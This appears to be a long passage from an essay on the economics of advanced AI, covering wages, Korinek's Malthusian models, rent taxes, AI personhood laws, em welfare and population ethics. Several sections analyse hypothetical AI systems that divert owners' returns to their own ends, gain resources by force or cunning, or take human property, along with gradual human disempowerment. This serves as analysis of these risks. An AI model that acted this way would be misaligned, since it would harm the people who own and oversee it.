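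In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin explain the hopeful view with an analogy to ants. People might trade with ants if ants could do useful work, because human time is valuable, and an AGI might trade with people for the same reason. How much people would receive depends on what the AGI's time is worth.

### Limits that apply only to AI

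The economics writer Noah Smith gives a stronger version of this reply in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that AI needs computing power, which people don't need for their own work. If computing power remains scarce, employers will reserve it for the most valuable uses and pay people well to do the rest. A shortage of chips makes AI copies expensive to employ, which helps the people who compete with them.

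If the example economy had only enough chips for 90 machines instead of 990, the human wage would be 3.2 rather than 1. More importantly, better technology would raise wages again, because the number of machines couldn't increase to absorb the gain. If productivity rose 3.2-fold, the human wage would return to 10.

For this to last, the limit must be hard to remove and must not apply to people. A limit on chips meets the second condition but probably not the first. With 90 machines, each earns 32 for an upkeep of 10, so building more would be very profitable. Land and energy are much harder to expand, but people need them too, so a shortage would raise the cost of living along with the cost of AI. Smith accepts that competition for energy could impoverish people, and suggests that governments might limit AI's energy use. Such a limit could protect wages indefinitely if governments kept enforcing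 it.

### Services that people want from people

The formula for the human wage assumes that employers don't care who does the work. But some customers do care, and a machine can't compete for a job that the customer wants a person to do. The economist Alex Imas has argued that such work will become more important as machines make other things cheap.

In the example with 990 machines, landowners receive 10,000 in rent. If they spend a tenth of it on services from the 100 people, each person earns 10, as much as before the machines arrived. If productivity then doubles, rent rises to 40,000 and each person earns 40. Wages grow with the economy again because these customers want services from people, and adding machines doesn't increase the supply of those.

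In Hanson's growth model, if services that only people can perform keep a 5% weight in production, the machine economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with it. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek similarly imagines a human economy in which machine-made goods keep getting cheaper and the "human touch" is the bottleneck.

So the outcome depends on whether people keep spending a reasonable share of their income this way. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system knew them perfectly, was always available and could draw on the skill of the world's best therapists. He also asks whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because no person provided it.

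Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to keep for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But they note that such jobs might not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to human ones. And with good enough robots, customers might not be able to tell whether they were dealing with a person.

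Some demand would probably survive both pressures. People watch human chess players although computers are much stronger, and they value competitions and friendships because of who takes part. Bostrom notes that the number of American horses later recovered to nearly 10 million, mostly because richer people wanted them for recreation. That recovery is an encouraging sign for demand, though the number is still far below its 1915 level.

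Human services support wages only if people who want them control a good part of the economy's income. In the example, half of output goes to the upkeep of machines, so nobody can spend that half on concerts. If machines owned the land, the rent might not reach human performers either. A few stars could also collect most of what customers spend, which would raise the average wage without helping most workers.

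### Could innovation outrun the machines?

AI could also keep wages up by speeding up research. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, machines do a growing share of research. This makes capital more productive, which pays for more research. Past a certain point, output and wages grow faster and faster and become infinite within a finite time. In Restrepo's model of automated science, growth doesn't explode, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Technology still grows steadily with computing power, and wages rise with it.

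Both results leave out fixed factors. Korinek and Suh expect these to eventually become bottlenecks for both research and production, but don't combine the two forces in one model. Under the condition from the first section, if the number of workers doubles every year and the fixed factor has a weight of only 0.1, productivity must grow by about 7% a year to keep wages from falling. That is far faster than rich countries have sustained, though automated research might achieve it for a while.

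Some of the innovation would also make machines cheaper to run or better at their work, which would lower the human wage in the formula. Rapid progress could still keep wages high for years or decades while the number of machines catches up, but not forever if productivity growth has physical limits.

### Wages by 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate what AI might do to the American economy by 2030 under three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities. Their working paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, was published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute. In the most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The table compares each scenario with an economy without AI, in which labour would receive 60% of income.

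| Scenario in 2030 | GDP | Labour's share of income | Total labour income | Wage in cognitive jobs | Wage in other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 59.4% | +0.6% | +0.4% | +1.1% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | +1.4% | −0.3% | +5.9% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | +0.5% | −11.5% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by a quarter but GDP is about a third larger, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Wages therefore don't necessarily fall when labour's share does, and capital owners can receive nearly all the gains without workers losing anything on average.

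However, the average hides large differences between occupations. Total pay in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, is 31% lower, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. People in other occupations gain about as much as cognitive workers lose.

The result also depends on how easily the economy can add capital, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI if the supply of capital responds only weakly to higher returns, but 30% higher if investors supply as much capital as the economy can use at the usual return. Workers do worst when companies widely use AI that is only slightly better than the people it replaces. Many workers then lose income, while GDP grows too little to compensate them easily.

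These scenarios cover a period when AI can't yet do most physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Wages for electricians and builders rise by a third in the extreme scenario because AI makes the rest of the economy richer without competing for their jobs. Capable robots would compete for these jobs, and the number of people able to do the work would no longer limit its supply.

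## Could people live on property instead of wages?

In the previous section's example, 990 machines cut the human wage from 10 to 1, while land rent rose to 10,000. If the 100 people owned the land in equal shares, each would also receive 100 in rent, for a total income of 101, about ten times the old wage. People could therefore live well after their labour had lost its value, provided they owned enough of the fixed factors and could keep them.

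### One model for people and machines

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models people and machines in the same way. It counts both a person's food and a machine's electricity as resources that a worker absorbs, whereas economists usually count the food as consumption and the electricity as investment. Both types of worker supply labour, and each type multiplies faster the more its members absorb. A machine's subsistence level is its upkeep. The same equations describe an entity that pursues goals and one that simply multiplies, so the model doesn't require machines to want anything.

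In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^a × (A₁L₁ + A₂L₂)^(1−a)

where T is the fixed factor, a is its importance, L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of people and machines, and A₁ and A₂ are the amounts of work that each person and each machine does. The economy comes to rest when output exactly covers the subsistence needs of both populations:

s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ = Y

Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this equation. In the efficient ones, which Korinek calls the dynamic Malthusian frontier, the economy couldn't support more people without supporting fewer machines. Where the economy settles on the frontier depends on who owns the fixed factor.

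The table applies this to the previous section's economy, in which a machine does the work of ten people but needs 10 to subsist, the same as one person. Here the human population has had time to adjust, so everyone ends up with exactly 10.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Total output | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a world without machines | 400 | 0 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| People | 1,111 | 889 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
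| People and machines, half each | 813 | 2,224 | 30,370 | 15,180 |
| Machines | 0 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

When people own all the land, a machine receives only its marginal product, which equals its upkeep, while people receive their wages and all the rent. The economy then supports the largest number of people it can, the human maximum. Korinek says this could describe a world where people also own the machines or one where the machines are "emancipated but broke". The numbers are the same in both cases, because owning a machine that earns only its upkeep brings no profit.

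When machines own the land, no people remain, because a person could earn only 0.5 but needs 10 to survive. The economy still functions, with machines producing for other machines. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs human customers.

Machines don't always help people, even when people own everything. They do so only if

(1 − a) × A₂/s₂ > A₁/s₁

With a = 0.5, a machine has to do more than twice as much work as a person for the same upkeep to increase the number of people the economy can support. A less productive machine would absorb more output than it added, so the economy could support fewer people. In the example, the human maximum is almost three times the population that the land could support without machines.

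If people lose half the land, their population falls by less than half, because the machines that own the other half multiply and their work raises the rent on the land people still own.

### Three conditions for survival

Korinek then lets machines become more and more productive. He concludes that the human marginal product and the human population both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

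1. People stay at the human maximum, which means that machines have no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to produce what people consume.
3. Machines need at least one good that can't be made without human labour.

The third condition holds today because people build the chips and run the power stations, but it would no longer hold with AGI. The concerts and human therapists discussed in the previous section don't satisfy it, because the customers for those services are people.

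The second condition may hold for a while. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that machines will at first compete mostly for scarce resources that are of little interest to people, such as silicon. But people need land and energy, and a growing machine population would eventually compete for both.

The remaining option is ownership. Korinek gives no proof of his result, and in the example the first condition is stricter than it needs to be. If people permanently kept half the land, they would share in any rise in rent. If each machine did the work of a hundred people instead of ten, this half could support about 7,600 people instead of 813. People must stop their share from shrinking towards nothing, but they don't have to own everything.

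### How long would the rent last?

Suppose a future economy produces 10^13 human subsistence incomes a year, 30% of this is rent, and there are 10 billion people. The rent comes to 3 × 10^12 subsistence incomes. If people own all the land and share it equally, each receives 300. If they own only 1% of it, each receives 3, which is still enough to live on.

A growing population would eventually use up this margin. The table shows what happens if output stays constant while the population doubles every 50 years (about 1.4% growth a year).

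| Share of land that people own | Rent per person at the start, in subsistence incomes | Years until it falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | about 410 |
| 10% | 30 | about 245 |
| 1% | 3 | about 80 |

Even a great fortune would support a growing population for only a few centuries. If the economy were ten times as productive, it would last another 166 years. Property therefore only delays the Malthusian trap unless people limit population growth.

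The countdown starts only when the human population begins to grow again, and the evidence on fertility suggests that this could be centuries away. If population and holdings stayed constant, the 300 subsistence incomes would last indefinitely. In the meantime, the greater danger is that people will lose their holdings.

### Selling and being outsaved

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people might sell their property because they may be less patient than AI systems, and because AI systems may earn more from the same land or energy than people would.

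The price of land depends on how patient the buyer is. Suppose a plot brings in 100 a year. It is worth 2,000 to someone who wants a 5% annual return, but 5,000 to someone content with 2%. If the less patient person owns the plot, both would gain from a sale at 3,000. The price could go higher still if the buyer could earn 200 a year from the plot instead of 100.

The family becomes poor when it spends the money, not when it sells the plot, since 3,000 in cash is worth more to an impatient owner than the land. The people with the most to lose are descendants who had no say in the sale, can't earn a living wage and can't afford to buy the land back.

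People can also fall behind without selling anything, if others save more. Suppose people own 99% of all property and patient investors own 1%, but the investors' holdings grow two percentage points faster each year. After about 230 years, each side owns half. After another 230, people own 1%, and their rent in the example above has fallen from 300 subsistence incomes to 3, even though the human population hasn't grown.

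The patient investors could be people. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would increase inequality among people. They note that the sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI, but an ordinary American couldn't buy one through a retirement account. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machinery and knowledge that make their cheap labour more productive. Trammell and Patel think the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated investors in AI will probably end up owning almost everything.

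The figure of 300 subsistence incomes per person applies only if everyone owns an equal share of the land. If a thousandth of the population owned all the land, each owner would receive 300,000 and everyone else would receive nothing. People as a group would still be at Korinek's human maximum, but nearly all would depend on gifts or public support.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider people who use technology to make themselves more intelligent. If only the rich could afford this, they might become so much more productive than others that they would effectively be a separate species. They would compete for land and energy much as machines would, but with full property rights from the start, so banning machines from owning property would not protect ordinary people from this competition.

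### Would machines have anything to save?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on a paper discussed below, argues that the Malthusian trap could protect human owners. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they receive wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of computing, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. People would then keep all disposable income. The notes add that people could use AI systems as investment advisers, so they wouldn't lose money through lack of skill.

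This argument is correct exactly at the Malthusian limit. Machines that earn only their upkeep can't buy land, however patient they are. But small departures from the limit matter because there is so much machine labour. Suppose that in the example above, the 70% of output that isn't rent goes entirely to machines as wages, and that these wages are 10% above upkeep, which was apparently Hanson's guess for ems. The machines could then save about 6 × 10^11 subsistence incomes a year, a fifth of all the rent. If they saved this much while people spent their rent, the machines would soon own a large part of the economy.

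An AI system with an unusual advantage could save and invest even if the typical system had nothing left over. Similarly, most companies in a competitive industry make little profit, but a few do much better and grow.

Machines could also control property that people own. Korinek mentions "agency rents", the extra that an agent can keep because the owner can't monitor everything it does. He describes large technology companies as forerunners of independent AI systems, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves and their shareholders have very limited control. If an AI-run company reinvested all its profits forever, a person who owned shares in it might never receive any income from the shares.

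*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition probably wouldn't push AI systems into owning capital, because someone who lets an AI system invest without supervision can compete as well as a system that invests for itself. This seems right as long as the system works for its owner. If the system can divert some of the returns to its own ends, cautious owners and owners who want to compete may have to choose different systems.

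Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, points out that machines might gain resources through force or superior cunning as well as trade, just as computer viruses already use other people's computers without having any property rights. Even a machine with no savings could steal, so the value of human ownership depends on the institutions that enforce it.

### Owners without political power

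Workers who lose their savings can rebuild them from their wages, but people who live entirely on property have no wages to live on if someone takes it. They depend on the state to protect their property, and the state may have less reason to do so once it no longer needs their work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any sudden seizure of power by AI. States have treated their citizens fairly well partly because they needed them to pay taxes and to serve as police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Even a dictator had to keep the security forces loyal. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the policing, the state has much less to lose by mistreating its citizens.

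Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. But even a rentier state needs people to run its offices and security forces. A state that had automated these jobs would depend on its citizens less than any government has so far.

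In a mild loss of influence, people would be rich and perhaps getting richer, but they would control a shrinking part of the economy. In a severe one, they could no longer afford land and energy, or companies would stop supplying some necessities because human customers had too little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the economy, politics and culture to affect one another. A company that gains from automation can spend part of its profits on lobbying and advertising, and so weaken the rules that protect people's incomes.

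*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose out in this way but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If their AI systems are honest and do what they want, the systems can warn them that they are about to lose control, and a group that small could probably agree to prevent it. It estimates that, if AI systems reliably do what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among a few.

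Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that leaders also face competition. A government that refuses to automate its army may fall behind its rivals, and companies that insist on human oversight may lose business. It is hard to judge how strong these pressures would be among a few states and companies, and the paper doesn't measure them. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while states still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power.

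For most people, it would matter little which side was right. If power ended up with a small group, everyone else's property would depend on that group's goodwill. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a fixed ruling caste with less reason to care about people. A few of its members could support billions of people with a tiny part of their income, but they would not have to.

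Today's pensioners show that people can live without wages and still have political power. But they aren't a good test of whether a whole population could do so, because their countries depend on other citizens' labour and most pensioners once worked themselves. No state has governed a population whose work it didn't need.

### Taxing rent

Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest remedy is for governments to tax rent and distribute the proceeds. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so it can transfer income without lowering output, whereas a tax on machines leads owners to build fewer of them. In the economy with 10^13 subsistence incomes, a tax of a third of one percent on all rent would give each of 10 billion people enough to subsist on. A 10% tax would give them 30 times as much.

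*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests taxing the wages of AI systems at more than 50% if they earn well above subsistence. Such a tax would work badly near the Malthusian limit. In the example with 100 people and 990 machines, under a 50% tax each machine would have to earn 20 before tax to cover its upkeep of 10. Only 240 machines would remain, and output would fall from 20,000 to 10,000. If the people owned the land and also received the tax revenue, their total income would fall from 10,100 to 7,600. A tax on rent alone would leave all 990 machines at work.

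In practice, tax officials would have to separate the rent on a plot from the return on anything built on it. If they taxed both, they would discourage building. Korinek and Stiglitz mention a similar difficulty in taxing the windfall on old machinery without discouraging investment in new machinery.

They also answer the objection that redistribution interferes with an efficient market. If people could have insured themselves before anyone knew who would gain from AI, the winners would have agreed to compensate the losers. Nobody could buy such insurance, because an insurer can't easily write a contract about something nobody has invented yet. On this view, the tax makes up for the missing insurance market.

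A national government can tax only the rent it can reach, and much of the world's rent could arise in a few countries. Trammell and Patel think a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, assuming the world stays stable and the rich don't become far more generous. Such a tax would require an unusual degree of agreement between states, and its revenue would have to reach citizens of countries that owned little of the AI economy and had no means of forcing anyone to pay.

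The tax also leaves people dependent on the state, a problem Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden." The government solves the economic problem, but it now provides its citizens' income instead of living on their taxes, and it could threaten to withhold that income. This is a reason to make the payments hard to cut, perhaps through a constitution or an independent fund, but not to abandon them, since people with neither wages nor property would be even more dependent without them.

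### Holdings that nobody can sell

To prevent people from selling their land, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a human "reservation". People start out with some of the scarce resources. If the law stops them from transferring these to AI systems, they can keep using them however high prices rise. A family that grows its food on its own land doesn't go hungry when machines bid up the price of farmland. Energy, unlike land, gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

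The ban would have to cover long leases and loans as well as sales, since an owner could give up nearly all the value of a plot by leasing it for 999 years or borrowing against a century of future rent. People would lose some income because they couldn't sell to the buyers who would pay most, but no generation could spend the property its descendants would inherit.

A reservation doesn't solve the problem of population growth. If each couple has four children and divides its holding equally among them, the average holding halves every generation. If one child inherits everything, the holding stays intact but the other children have nothing.

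The law also can't protect the reservation from everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposals assume superintelligent AI systems won't use their power to take the property anyway. But seizing a right that nobody can legally sell would at least be an open breach of the law, while millions of voluntary sales could have the same effect without anyone breaking a rule.

### An income tied to factor prices

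The remaining proposal is a regular income that rises with the price of scarce resources. It would give people much the same protection as owning land, without each person having to own a plot.

The choice of price index would matter a great deal. If goods that need a lot of land or energy quadrupled in price while machine-made goods fell to a quarter of their old price, a person who spent half their income on each would need about 2.1 times as much money to buy the same things. But if the goods that rose in price made up only a tenth of the whole economy, average prices would fall by more than a third, and an income tied to that average would fall with them.

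In his slides, Korinek lists a guaranteed subsistence income among the long-run options and notes that technology may lower its cost. Cheaper ways to grow food or heat homes would let the same land support more people. But an income set at subsistence would give people little share in the wealth around them, while a fixed share of total rent would grow with the economy. In the example, a tenth of the rent would again be worth 30 subsistence incomes per person, and more if machines became more productive.

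The three remedies fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to combine them. A government could leave some land and energy rights with individuals, which would make those rights harder for a later government to take, and pay everyone a share of the rent on the rest.

### The law in 2026

Several American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho enacted the first in July 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2. At the end of June, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, however, counts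 Tennessee among the states that have already passed a law, which would make four.

Ohio's bill, as introduced, would forbid AI systems to own property or hold a leadership position in a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A Missouri bill would also bar them from owning property, according to Fox News.

These measures resemble Korinek's first condition but don't guarantee it. A company is a legal person and can own the land and power stations that its AI systems use. Ohio's ban on AI leadership would make it harder for a system to run such a company openly, but a human director could still approve whatever the system recommended. The laws also don't stop a few people from acquiring most of the property.

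The Regulatory Review considers such laws premature and too categorical, because they permanently close a question that researchers are still studying. Lawmakers could protect human property without deciding whether AI systems can be conscious. For example, they could reserve some land and energy for people while letting an AI system keep its wages and sign contracts. At the Malthusian limit, such a system would have no wages left over to save, even though it had the right to save them.

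## Would life in a Malthusian future be bad?

A digital mind whose wages just cover its upkeep has nothing left to save, but it isn't necessarily unhappy. To judge a future full of such minds, we need to know whether they have experiences, how well each of them lives, and how many there are.

### What a subsistence income buys

A farm labourer's income is a good guide to his comfort, because he spends most of it on food, fuel and shelter. Running a digital mind requires spending on computers, energy and cooling, and pleasant virtual surroundings add little to that cost. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that a blog reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom imagines emulations working in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, with no noise, fumes or insects.

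Leisure would still be expensive. *The Age of Em* assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an hour of leisure costs about as much as an hour of work. Company would be expensive too, because every intelligent character in a virtual world is another mind that someone has to pay to run. An em at subsistence might therefore live in a virtual palace but have no servants and little free time.

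Retirement is cheap only if the retiree runs slowly and so experiences less time. If upkeep is 10 a year at full speed, a retiree who runs at a thousandth of that speed costs 0.01 a year. Savings of 1 that earn 1% interest would support this retiree indefinitely, but a century would feel like about five weeks.

Bostrom thinks we could infer little about how emulations feel from their living conditions, because engineers could adjust a digital mind's mood with the equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made workers most productive. Competition would push emulations that own themselves in the same direction, since those in a less productive mood would earn less and could afford fewer copies of themselves.

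Nobody knows which moods make workers most productive. If joyful eagerness works best in most jobs, Bostrom accepts that the em economy could be close to a paradise. If an anxious determination to avoid mistakes works best, life could be far worse than in the Malthusian past. He imagines someone running on a steep treadmill who won't get a break until they die in 49 years.

Human happiness offers some weak evidence. Bostrom reports that people surveyed around the world rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and that national income has only a modest effect. This suggests that moderate happiness has been useful in many circumstances. But it may have been useful for reasons that wouldn't apply to emulations. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that a person was healthy and well liked. If so, people are more cheerful than their work requires, and an employer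 who could inspect a worker's mind directly would have no reason to preserve the excess.

### Can a poor life be worth living?

Hanson believes that most ems would find their lives worth living. *The Age of Em* argues that productive people tend to be happier, and that an em economy would copy the most productive people. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson adds that poor ems need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion. They would also escape the shame of low status, because nearly everyone around them would be just as poor.

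He also points out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived on subsistence incomes. Caplan replies that no parent would be comforted to hear this about their own child. Although poverty has been normal for most of history, we need other evidence to show that poor lives are good.

Poor people usually want to go on living, which is some evidence that their lives are not bad. *No, human life was not a misery until the 1950s*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that even people who deny that it is good to be alive often act as if it were. The author's uncle repeatedly said that he no longer wanted to live, yet took care to avoid Covid. But natural selection would make animals avoid death whether or not they enjoyed life. The evidence would be even weaker for digital minds, because an engineer could give them a strong wish to survive without making their lives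 any better.

The first argument against em life is that the working hours would be long. *The Age of Em* suggests that ems might work 12 hours in each day they experience. People in Germany, France and the United States worked similarly long hours in the early nineteenth century. However, human workers could hope that later generations would have more free time, while ems at a Malthusian limit could not.

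Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work. On the website of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he writes that they would last only a few hours before they end or retire. In *The Age of Em*, ems see a spur's end as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. This makes sense if a person survives as long as some copy carries on. But if each copy is a separate person, billions of people would die every day, each with a lifetime of memories and plans for the next morning. Ems might sincerely reject this description, but competition would favour ems that rejected it, because those that accepted it would be unlikely to agree to make spurs.

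Shocks are another danger. If wages are 50% above upkeep, a worker who saves the whole surplus can put aside a year's upkeep in two years. At 10% it takes ten years, and at 1% it takes a hundred. So it matters whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, the question Bayesian Investor raised. If slightly higher energy prices increased upkeep by 5%, workers with a 1% margin could no longer cover their upkeep. Running more slowly wouldn't help, because their earnings would fall in the same proportion.

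For a human population, such a shock can mean famine. Ems could store backups and wait out the shock. *The Age of Em* estimates that they could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of experience. But somebody would have to want to restart them, and in an economy where anyone can copy the best workers, an average worker's backup might never be restarted.

Workers on low wages can also differ in how free they are. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, one commenter says that low pay is nothing like slavery, and that most poor people in history did not live like slaves. But Caplan expects most ems to be slaves in effect. Hanson argues that employers rarely use pain today because it motivates skilled workers badly. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard for fear of execution.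 An em that couldn't refuse work or leave would have no protection if its owner decided that threats worked.

Ems who could end their own lives would have some protection. *The Age of Em* predicts that they would usually have this right, and Bostrom would like minds to have a way out if life became worse than not existing. A mind that was free to end its life would go on living only while it thought its life worth continuing. But an owner might be able to remove a mind's wish to die without removing its suffering.

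Emulations that closely resemble today's most productive people seem more likely to have fairly good lives than lives of drudgery, because many such people enjoy their work. This becomes less certain the more freely engineers can redesign a mind and the less say that mind has in the changes.

### Fewer good lives or many more poor ones?

Even if we knew how well each being lived, we would still have to decide how much their number matters. One world might have 10^10 beings with a welfare of 100 each, and another 10^14 beings with a welfare of 0.1 each. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, so lives in the larger world are barely worth living.

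*Population Ethics*, an online survey of the subject, distinguishes several ways to compare such worlds. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of beings. A critical-level view sets a level above zero, here 1, then adds the amount by which each life exceeds it and subtracts the amount by which any life falls short.

| | 10^10 beings at 100 | 10^14 beings at 0.1 |
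|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Average welfare | 100 | 0.1 |
| Total relative to a critical level of 1 | 9.9 × 10^11 | −9 × 10^13 |

On the total view, the larger world is ten times as good. On the average view, it is a thousandth as good. On a critical-level view with the level set at 1, it would be better if none of its inhabitants existed.

Under the total view, a small error about average welfare can mean mistaking a very bad outcome for a very good one. If average welfare in the larger population were −0.1 instead of 0.1, its total would be −10^13, a harm ten times as large as all the good in the smaller world. If 0.1 and −0.1 are the only possibilities, the larger world has the higher expected total only when the chance of 0.1 is above 55%. Someone who accepts the total view but is unsure whether em lives would be good may therefore have reason to avoid such a future.

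Nor does the total view generally favour the trap itself. We can see this in the first section's economy, if people share all output and welfare rises by the same amount each time income doubles. Total welfare is then proportional to

L × ln(y/z)

where L is the population, y is income per head and z is the income at which a life is neither good nor bad. The total is largest when y = z × e^a, which is about 1.65z with a = 0.5. If z is also the subsistence income, total welfare in the trap is zero, and the best population is only 37% of the one at which the trap settles. But if people can already live well on a subsistence income, say because it is twice z, even more people than the trap supports would raise the total. The total view thus supports a Malthusian future only if life at subsistence is clearly good.

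### The repugnant conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this because enough tiny amounts of welfare can add up to any sum.

We can also reach this conclusion without assuming the total view. *The Repugnant Conclusion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a step-by-step argument. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 100, and we add ten billion more at 50, who take nothing from the others. This doesn't seem to make the world worse, because the new lives are worth living. If we then bring everyone to 76, slightly above the average of 75, we increase both average welfare and equality, which seems to be an improvement. The population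 has doubled, and everyone's welfare is 24% below the original 100. After 25 such rounds, about 3 × 10^17 people have a welfare of about 0.1.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and blame our discomfort with it on a failure to imagine very large numbers. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, grants that people make such mistakes, for example about what natural selection can achieve in millions of years. But he thinks we can understand the belief that no number of barely good lives would be enough, even if we can't picture the numbers.

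The average view avoids the conclusion but has stranger implications. If everyone has a welfare of −100, adding ten billion people at −99 raises the average, so according to this view, adding these miserable people makes the world better.

A critical level avoids only the version in which lives fall below that level. With a critical level of 1, ten trillion lives at 1.1 are still better than ten billion at 100. Parfit also objects to how these views treat lives between zero and the critical level. If such lives have negative value, then 10^14 beings at 0.1 are worse than 800 billion beings at −100, whose lives are full of suffering. Parfit could not see how this view could be true. If such lives count for nothing, it makes no difference whether they are decent or barely worth living.

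Short-lived copies, or spurs, create a further problem for critical levels. Suppose one em has a lifetime welfare of 10. A thousand spurs could have the same experiences between them, with a welfare of 0.01 each. Total welfare is 10 in both cases. But with a critical level of 1, the single life has a value of 9 and the thousand short ones have a combined value of −990. Anyone who uses a critical level must therefore decide whether a spur has a life of its own or is an episode in a longer one.

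Another proposal is that additional good lives matter less and less as the population grows, so that their combined value never passes some limit. Parfit objects that the billionth life of torment is as bad as the first, and he sees no plausible reason to treat good lives differently.

Parfit's own solution is to deny that enough small goods always outweigh great ones. On this "lexical" view, adding lives worth living always adds value, with no upper limit on the total, but no number of lives without the best things in life would be better than many lives that have them. The usual objection is that there can't be a sharp line between two nearly identical qualities of life. Parfit answers that such comparisons are often imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor may be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the less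 successful writer is clearly worse off than the more successful one. A series of steps can therefore make things worse overall even if no single step does.

On the lexical view, it matters what a poor life lacks. Parfit describes a world of drab lives, with nothing bad in them and very little good, and another in which great goods and great evils almost cancel out. In a third, people live very briefly, perhaps for one ecstatic hour. He finds the conclusion much less repugnant in the third world, because some of the best things in life would still exist. A happy spur would resemble these short-lived people, while a mind that did only dull work would resemble the people with drab lives.

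None of this applies if subsistence wages turn out to be enough for a good life. A being can be poor in the economic sense without having a life that is barely worth living. At a welfare of 50 each, the 10^14 beings would have a total welfare of 5 × 10^15, and each would be well above the critical level. Only the average view would then clearly favour the smaller world.

In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues, who hold quite different views, agree that avoiding the repugnant conclusion shouldn't be the main goal of population ethics, and that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies it. This seems reasonable, given how badly the alternatives can go wrong. But several views are compatible with this, and they differ on whether a vast and poor population would be very good or very bad.

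### Would there be anyone there?

Every entry in the table assumes that the beings have experiences. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asks whether competition might eliminate even experience. He doesn't predict this, but he aims to weaken our confidence that evolution, which has produced consciousness and culture so far, will continue to produce things we value.

Bostrom describes two ways it could fail. In one, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into parts, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect them to parts from other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and become cheaper. Minds start by buying arithmetic when they need it, then have a language module put their thoughts into words, and finally let another module run their personal affairs. Those that prefer to think for themselves gradually lose out to more efficient minds.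 The result could be a rich and very complex civilisation with no conscious beings, which he calls an "uninhabited society".

In the other scenario the workers remain conscious but have lost humour, love, games, art and friendship. We enjoy these things because pursuing them helped our ancestors reproduce. Perhaps the most successful workers of the future will do nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

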